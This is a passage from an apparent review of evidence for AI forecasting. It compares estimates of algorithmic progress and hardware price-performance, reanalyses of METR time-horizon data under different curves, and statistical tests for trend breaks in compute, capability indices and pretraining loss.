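Newer studies measure ability with benchmarks (standard tests) instead of text prediction, and they find faster progress. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale covering 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k·ln F + b,

where C is a model's ability on this scale, F is its training computation, k is the return to computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb a year, the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) a year.

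The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, so that better algorithms wouldn't affect it. Three generations of Llama models were suitable, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6 a year.

The result is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. With Δb held at 0.297, lowering k from 0.20 (Llama 2) to 0.12 (Llama 3.1) raises the yearly factor from 4.4 to 12. Across the three generations, with Δb uncertain as well, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Using the same scale of ability, Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from all models at once, which gave a yearly factor of 2.7 at the frontier of ability, and ran an ordinary regression on computation and date, which gave about 20.

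The fastest widely cited rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in computation needed to match an ability that an earlier model already reached. For each of a series of scores on an index of AI ability, the analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training computation than any before. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

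One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which are both widely thought to have used a lot of computation for their ability. Leaving them out lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and did not change the median, and the critic withdrew the point. A better objection is that slopes for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest slope is for a score that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less computation. It is implausible that algorithms improved that much in a week.

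Other features of the method probably raise the estimated rate. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which uses computation that the training figure leaves out. The MIRI author accepts benchmark tuning as a limitation but considers the computation used to run models a minor factor in judging dangerous abilities.

The table gives all rates in orders of magnitude a year. Intervals are 95% unless marked.

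| Study | Quantity measured | Data | Central rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training computation to match AlexNet | 15 retrained models, 2012–2019 | 0.23 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Effective compute in image recognition | Published models since 2012 | 0.40 | 0.14–1.02 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training computation for a given text-prediction error | About 231 models, 2012–2023 | 0.43 | 0.25–0.80 |
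| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Same, at small scale | Experiments and literature, 2012–2023 | Under 0.18 | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | Same, at the scale of 2023 | Extrapolated experiments | 0.32 | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Training computation for a given benchmark ability | Models since 2023; k from 12 Llama models | 0.78 | 0–1.7 (range across Llama generations) |
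| MIRI | Least training computation to match an earlier score | Models from 2023–2025 | 1.2 (median), 1.76 (weighted) | 0.3–2.3 (80%, author's judgment) |

### Hardware price-performance

Estimates for hardware are much closer together. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most used to train AI) released between 2006 and 2021. Across all the GPUs, computation per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. The doubling time was 2.1 years for GPUs commonly used in machine-learning research and almost 3 years for the top GPUs at each date.

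*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI figure of 30% growth a year, which is almost the same as the rate for all 470 GPUs. Epoch AI's figure for the period since 2023 is higher, at 49% a year, but it covers a much shorter period. *From AGI to ASI* puts the average over six decades at about 1.5-fold a year, which is also close to 0.18 orders of magnitude.

These hardware rates all lie between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude per year. A forecaster who picks the wrong end of that range will be off by 0.4 orders of magnitude after five years, a factor of 2.5. For algorithms, the difference between 0.32 and 1.2 grows to about 4.4 orders of magnitude over the same period. Hardware progress is easier to measure because chips have prices and rated speeds, while algorithmic progress has to be inferred from the performance gains that added computation does not explain.

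### Spread within and between studies

A single study's interval can leave out much of the uncertainty about the growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, Ho and colleagues' 2024 interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.3, or roughly 30% of the growth rate. On the same scale, the four central rates for language models at large scale (0.32, 0.43, 0.78 and MIRI's median of 1.2) have a standard deviation of about 0.6. By this rough calculation, the variance between studies is about four times the variance implied by Ho and colleagues' interval.

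Four estimates are too few to measure a spread well, and they aren't independent. For example, both studies that found faster progress rely on Epoch AI's figures for training computation, and Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 2024 result. The wide range across Llama generations could also account for much of the difference between the 2024 and 2025 papers, even if both measured the same thing.

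Part of the spread is real disagreement. The 2.7-fold and 20-fold results in the 2025 paper use the same scale of ability and estimate the same quantity, so at most one can be right. They differ because computation and algorithms improved together, and each method attributes a different share of the progress to each. Data from more models of the same kind would not help much to resolve this, but training old recipes at today's scale, or new ones at small scale, would help.

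Other differences come from definitions. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not later improvements such as training a model to reason. MIRI's estimate includes these improvements and the advantage of learning from stronger existing models. A catch-up rate of 16-fold a year and a pre-training rate of 2.7-fold can therefore both be correct. The studies also cover different years, so a real acceleration after 2023 could explain some of the gap.

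Estimates can also be similar in value but measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 result. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year, which the essay says probably counts some hardware gains twice. The third, from another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, is for the cost of running models after training. The essay attributes the fall in cost mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Averaging the three would give a rate that looks precise but doesn't describe any one quantity.

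### Which rate a forecasting model needs

For a model of frontier ability, such as the small Monte Carlo model at the start, the relevant rate is how fast training efficiency improves at the scale of the largest runs. The rates from Ho and colleagues in 2024 and from Gundlach and colleagues' large runs are suitable, with an addition for later training stages if the model includes them. These rates hold only while computation keeps growing as it did in the data.

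If some of the efficiency gain depends on scale, the forecaster should link efficiency growth to growth in computation. Suppose computation grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and efficiency by 0.4, and half of the efficiency gain comes from growing scale. If growth in computation halves to 0.35, efficiency growth falls to 0.3, and the two together take 8.5 years to rise by 5.5 orders of magnitude. A model that drew the two inputs independently would leave efficiency growth at 0.4 and give 7.3 years.

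The distinction matters most when a model holds computation fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, ability stops improving some time after computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. Past trends cannot rule this out, because computation kept growing throughout the period they cover.

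Tadepalli also holds computation fixed, but the model's efficiency input is for running AI systems rather than training them. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the return on efficiency exceeds 1, and the central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Because the estimate is so close to 1, using a faster catch-up rate or a slower small-scale rate could reverse the central result.

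Catch-up rates can be used to forecast how soon other developers will be able to match today's best models, and therefore how long a legal limit on training computation would remain effective. They are too fast for forecasting progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from.

Training costs fall because of cheaper hardware as well as better software and data. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, which is close to the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. But the essay on algorithmic progress attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100, or 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, for software and data. A forecaster who used 0.40 for algorithms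 and then added a hardware trend would count the cheaper hardware twice.

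## Reanalyses of AI task-length data: one dataset, several futures

METR publishes its time-horizon data, so other researchers can use the same measurements to see how much a forecast depends on the analysis. Curves that fit these data about equally well give central dates two and a half years apart for the same distant milestone.

### From task results to a doubling time

METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It usually pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. To turn one model's results into a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve:

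P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on tasks of about 15 minutes.

The second stage fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days from the nested bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. The 207-day figure quoted earlier comes from a later version that includes o3.

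Kwa and colleagues also tested how precisely the data determine when models will reach one-month tasks, defined as 167 working hours. For each source of error, they perturbed the data 10,000 times and extrapolated again. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, varied the task weighting and fitting method, and multiplied task lengths by random errors. With all these sources combined, the 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031, somewhat later than in the second version. Most of the spread came from the limited sample of tasks and attempts. Every extrapolation still used a straight line, so the interval does not include uncertainty about the shape of the trend.

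The projected date for reaching a one-month horizon depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month. At 218 days per doubling, that takes 4.8 years. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

### Wide intervals for models, a narrow one for the trend

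The 95% interval quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval for the doubling time is much narrower, at about 19% either way.

The slope is more certain because the models share much of their error. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI models. If METR happened to pick easy ones, every model's horizon would be too long. Let the measured log horizon of model j be its true value plus a shared error u and a separate error e. The least-squares slope is

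slope = Σ(t_j − t̄)·y_j / S,

where y_j is the measured log horizon, t_j the release date, t̄ the average date and S the sum of squared distances from it. The distances from the average date add up to zero, so u drops out. A shared error moves the whole line up or down without tilting it.

Errors that depend on task length do not cancel, because the horizons of newer models depend on longer tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), for example, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, keeping 155 of the old ones, some in revised form. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, barely within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, which is the range that an entirely new set of tasks might give.

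The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Kwa argues in a note that errors in these estimates hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The errors could still distort the estimate of how much growth sped up in 2025.

### Which modelling assumptions matter

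In March 2026, METR reported how far its estimates for recent models move under other reasonable choices.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Usually within 5–10%; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower; anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
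| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower |

METR's published intervals cover only the first row, but they are so wide that the alternatives generally fall inside them.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% point, the time horizon, towards longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve, the time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

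Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates. METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the method is very imprecise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

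These corrections mostly lower the estimates for the newest models, so they shift the trend down and modestly reduce its slope. If the correction grew steadily from zero for GPT-4 in early 2023 to 35% for Opus 4.6 three years later, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 142, well within the original estimate's interval of 107 to 161.

A deeper assumption is that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces that line with a flexible curve, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's estimates predicted results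 on unseen task families better than a version of METR's method did, by all 12 measures used.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend so far. But even if ability rose steadily, the time horizon would grow rapidly as models crossed the flat stretch, and longer tasks could also have flat or steep stretches. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and a 125-year task, at 2,000 working hours a year, is more than 8,000 times as long.

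### Four curves through the same points

Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) replaces METR's two stages with one Bayesian model. Each AI model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of success. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but individual tasks can be easier or harder than average for their length. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

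Moss then fitted four curves to ability over time. A straight line implies exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic allows that growth to accelerate, a power law allows it to speed up or slow down, and an S-curve has a ceiling. The table gives mean dates for reaching a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals.

| Curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
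| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The four versions predicted task results equally well, each with a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) of 0.067. But this is a weak test of the curves, because every AI model has its own estimated ability, and a version can predict a model's results well even if the curve fits that ability poorly. A better test would leave out the newest models and compare the curves' forecasts for them, but there are so few models that it would have few forecasts to score.

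Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because his analysis treats the human times as known exactly. This includes the interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months around the line's doubling time of 4.3 months.

In a reply to the post, Kwa of METR pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only the newer suite. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best, and that the other curves would fit the early data poorly. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data and found that their scores were still close. He also found a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

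In a second dispute, Moss argued that METR overstated the 80% time horizon about tenfold by ignoring how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, answered that METR's success curves already account for this variation, and Moss conceded that he had misdescribed the method. For Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes and Moss about 5. Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that Moss's result was low because it combined errors in estimated task lengths with real differences in difficulty.

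The choice of curve affects the forecast dates more than this disagreement about the level does. Moss calculated the 80% horizon in two ways that differ roughly tenfold. Changing the calculation moves the date for 125-year tasks by 20 months under the straight line and 10 months under the quadratic, while changing the curve moves it by about three years or more.

### Has growth already begun to level off?

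In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, when the horizon grows by the most minutes per day, was 6 June 2025. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth but did not claim that a plateau was certain.

The S-curve result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, while Kwa and colleagues at METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 30% error on a three-hour horizon therefore counts about 2,000 times as much in the S-curve fit as a 30% error on a four-minute one, so the newest models almost entirely determine the curve. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR's curve was not fitted to minimise errors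 in minutes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the models released just before and after June 2025 were 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling within months. METR's main estimate for that model was 12 hours, and the lowest of its noise-corrected estimates was over 5 hours.

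A later plateau remains possible. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when the record covers only the rising part of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves with staggered starts can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, so a smooth record is weak evidence of continued growth. In their account, larger models drove the first wave, training models to reason drove the second, and exponential growth will continue only if developers find a third.

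### Averaging over curves

A forecaster who can't choose a curve can again pick one at random in each run of a Monte Carlo model, with chosen weights. If the dates in Moss's results are treated as roughly normal, equal weights on the straight line and the quadratic give a standard deviation of 1.5 years for the date of reaching 125-year tasks, compared with 0.6 years for the straight line alone. The combined 95% range runs from about mid-2028 to mid-2033, and nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the difference between the curves. For one-month tasks, which are closer to the data, that share is just under three fifths.

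The choice between the straight line and the quadratic also changes the input distribution for the growth rate. Going from one-month to 125-year tasks is a 1,500-fold increase. The mean dates for these two task lengths are 46 months apart on the straight line, or one doubling every 4.4 months, and 25 months apart on the quadratic, or one every 2.4 months. These are growth rates of 0.83 and 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. Averaging over the two curves therefore gives a distribution with two separate peaks, and the sampling error of the straight line covers only the peak at the lower growth rate.

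The pooled probability depends as much on the weight given to each curve as on the curves themselves. The straight line implies a chance of under 1% that models reach 125-year tasks before 2031, while the quadratic implies well over 80%. The pooled probability is about 17% if the quadratic has a weight of one fifth, and about 70% if it has a weight of four fifths.

The data barely favour any curve, so they give little basis for weighting one over another. Korenblit, who extended Moss's model, compared a straight line with a line that bends in early 2024. A method that chooses weights by predictive accuracy gave the bent line 64% of the weight, but Korenblit described the two fits as almost equal. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range he had assumed before seeing any data.

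Any reason for preferring one curve must therefore come from outside the data. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do everything human experts can, on tasks of any length, would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build one, growth must first become faster than exponential. AI systems that speed up AI research would also accelerate growth, while limits on computing power would slow it. These arguments don't establish when growth will change or by how much. According to Kwa's January note, changing how sharply growth accelerates in a published AI Futures Project model can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

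Forecasters can make this judgment visible by publishing each curve's result beside the pooled one. Readers who prefer other weights can then recalculate the forecast without refitting the curves.

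## Trend breaks found in AI data

Forecasters can check whether growth has already changed pace, even if they cannot tell which curve it will follow in the future. Researchers have reported trend breaks in training computation, AI ability, pretraining and chip sales. For each break, forecasters must choose which years to fit, and that choice can change the estimated growth rate by more than its sampling error.

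### Searching for a bend

To look for a break, a researcher compares two models of the same data. One is a straight line. The other is a line with a bend,

y(t) = k + g·t + h·max(0, t − τ) + e,

where τ is the break date. The term with h is zero before τ, so the growth rate is g before the break and g + h after it. For any one value of τ, ordinary least squares gives the other parameters. The researcher tries many values and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

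The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because it becomes the straight line when h is zero. The researcher therefore penalises its two extra parameters, h and τ. The usual penalty is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln n,

where n is the number of points, RSS the sum of squared errors and p the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC wins. With 17 points, two extra parameters cost 5.7, so the bend has to cut the squared error by at least 28%. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges 2 per parameter instead of ln n, which makes it more lenient for any series of eight or more points.

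Economists often use Bai–Perron tests for series that may have several breaks. For each number of breaks, the researcher finds the dates that minimise the total squared error, subject to a minimum segment length. The researcher then adds breaks one at a time, as long as each improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Why the search changes the odds

If a researcher chooses the break date before seeing the data, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for 5% of series whose trend is actually straight. If the researcher instead tries every date and tests only the best one, the false alarm rate rises to about 20% for a long series with independent errors and a search over the middle 80% of dates. To bring the rate back to 5%, the change in slope has to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Bai–Perron tests use higher thresholds for this reason.

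BIC only partly solves the problem because it counts the break date as one ordinary parameter. With 17 evenly spaced points, it would still select a bend in roughly one in six series whose underlying trend is straight.

Trend-break tests give more false positives when shocks accumulate. A random walk with constant drift wanders away from any straight line, so a line with a bend often fits it well even though the drift never changed. Perron showed that a break can make fading shocks look permanent, and it is just as easy to mistake permanent shocks for a break.

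### Training computation

The best-known breaks in AI data are in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which covers more than 120 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, then about every six months from some point between 2010 and 2012. Around 2015 or 2016, large companies began to train systems with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other systems from the same year, and the compute used for these larger systems doubled about every ten months.

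The third era is a separate line above the main one rather than a change in its slope, so it depends on which systems count as large-scale. Epoch AI tried several thresholds and got similar growth rates, but called the eras one of the more speculative parts of the work. Epoch AI also used the same dataset to correct a 2018 estimate by Amodei and Hernandez, who had found a doubling time of 3.4 months from only about 15 systems.

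By May 2024, Epoch AI had computation estimates for 333 notable models. It redefined the frontier as the models that ranked in the top ten for training computation when they appeared, and it searched for the break date with the lowest BIC, keeping at least ten models on each side. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems, complicated the search because they used far more computation than other systems of their time, most of it to simulate games. The table gives the yearly growth multiple after the break, or over the whole period for the single line.

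| Model of frontier growth | With AlphaGo: growth | BIC | Without AlphaGo: growth | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line, 2010–2024 | 5.3 | 239.3 | 5.3 | 222.4 |
| Bend in 2018 | 3.3 | 201.4 | 4.2 | 201.5 |
| Bend and jump in 2018 | 4.4 | 195.1 | 4.8 | 203.2 |

The evidence for a slowdown is strong with or without the two AlphaGo models, but the later growth rate is uncertain. If the trend line can change slope but not jump, including them lowers the later rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Including them also makes a line with a jump the best fit, with a later rate of 4.4-fold a year. Over five years, 5.3-fold annual growth gives about ten times as much computation as 3.3-fold growth. Epoch AI preferred to exclude the two models and summarised recent frontier growth as about fourfold a year.

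Whether a break appears also depends on which models are included. Across all 333 notable models, no trend with a break fit the data reliably better than a single line. Among the ten largest language models at each date, growth slowed around mid-2020 to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started small, grew quickly until they were as large as the largest AI systems of any kind, and then grew at the same pace as those systems.

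### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a record. A line with one bend, fitted to those 17 models' scores, rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that.

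Adding the bend lowered BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1 in its favour if both models were equally plausible beforehand. If a straight line had seemed four times as likely beforehand, the odds would be only 1.4 to 1. By a rough calculation that assumes independent errors, the probability of a bend this large appearing by chance is under 1% at a date fixed in advance, and about 4% when the date is chosen by searching the data.

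Resampling the models gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of resamples. That figure measures how much the result depends on which models are included. It is not the probability that the break is real, because every resample comes from the same data, which contain the bend even if chance produced it.

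Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up. Epoch AI found that it was 40% faster from October 2024, but the break date is uncertain here too. Refitting the bent line thousands of times to METR's record-setting models, leaving out a random fifth of them each time, gives a median break date in April 2024, with the middle half of the dates between February and May. In one refit in twenty, the break falls at the start of 2023 or earlier. Even this spread is probably too narrow, because leaving out a fifth of the points gives only about half the true standard error for a statistic as simple as an average.

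### Eight curves and four datasets

A bend is only one way for growth to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves. In the table, y is a score or the logarithm of the time horizon, and t is time.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Piecewise line | One bend if BIC favours it, otherwise a single line |
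| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(c·t) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast later models. This is a harder test than fit to past data, on which Moss's four curves tied. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. To test how stable each ranking was, Epoch dropped observations and counted how often a different curve ranked first.

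| Dataset | Best predictor |
|---|---|
| Capabilities Index | Reasoning split |
| METR time horizon, logarithm | Reasoning split |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Reasoning split |
| Index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark | Single line |

On the datasets where separate trends for reasoning and other models predicted best, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For each dataset, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Researchers chose the two categories after seeing that reasoning models did well, which gives the split an advantage that no forecaster had at the time.

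An update using data from September 2026 puts growth in the index at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Epoch AI built its prediction interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around each line. The 90% interval for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 is 166.2 to 176.4. Like the earlier intervals, it assumes that the current line continues. If growth had fallen back to the slower rate after the last record in June 2026, the trend would reach about 165.6 by 1 January 2027, which is below the interval.

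### Cause or artefact

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models but cannot isolate the cause, because within a few months developers began to use much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), spend more computation on each answer, and have models write out their reasoning.

The timing seems to count against this explanation, since the best-fitting break in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning model. The method could account for the gap, because a fitted line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen early to match a sudden rise. A jump in September could therefore produce a bend in spring. Developers may also have been using reinforcement learning on coding tasks before they released models that reason at length.

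nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, splits the index by developer. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. Because the frontier consists of whichever models are best, it followed OpenAI after the first break and Anthropic after the second. On this reading, two developers each adopted the same method once, and the frontier has not doubled its pace twice. A forecaster who counted two accelerations of the whole field would expect further ones too readily.

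The two measures may also share an artefact that makes steady progress look like an acceleration. Some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others, meaning that a small gain in ability raises the score more. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, and in the index they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks have a similar divide, with single software actions making up roughly the easiest quarter and longer projects the rest. The time-horizon trend bends at about the point where models had mastered the easiest quarter. If these differences between tasks produced both apparent accelerations, the agreement between the measures would be weak evidence that progress sped up.

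The index is partly protected because its formula gives each benchmark its own sharpness, but this works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. METR's formula has no such term for tasks. The WeirdML result fits the artefact explanation, since a single benchmark does not join old tests to new ones. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. A break would be hard to detect anyway, because there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

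### How soon a break becomes visible

In their paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect a known acceleration in simulated data. In one typical set-up, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 models released over ten years, with ability growing at a steady rate that doubled at the start of 2027. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They estimated ability from the remaining scores, fitted a bent line to the record-setting models, and declared an acceleration if the slope rose by more than a set ratio.

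When noise was moderate and every model sped up, they detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. They detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner than a doubling.

The method also raised many false alarms. In data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration were under way one time in ten and the method never missed one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

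On real data, the same method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024. This was just under the twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged the break that researchers now discuss most. Adding sparse data from before 2023 reduced the acceleration to about 1.7-fold.

### The breaks of 2026

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

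Because the test text never changed, combining old and new benchmarks cannot explain this break. But the steeper segment covers less than a year of one company's models, and the loss leaves out a large part of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. That could be why the loss shows no break in 2024. The Capabilities Index shows no second break in data up to August 2026. Its latest record, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, was half a point above the existing trend.

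gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a simpler explanation than a lasting acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of research and unused computing power took effect together. If so, the fast rate is temporary and the slow one was unusually low. Four years at 0.022 followed by nine months at 0.156 average about 0.043 a year, twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one.

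It is also unclear whether Anthropic's models show a one-time jump or a new slope. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates placed Anthropic's Mythos model on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run, and stressed that one model barely changes a trend.

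By November, more models were available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of Anthropic's index, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the chart with different subsets of models. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the points well. A forecaster who fits only a change in growth rate would count part of that jump as permanently faster growth.

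Epoch AI found that growth in chip sales slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. If the computation used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would double every year relative to chip sales. A model that bases its computing input on training runs alone would leave out the limit that chip sales place on this growth.

### Choosing the years to fit

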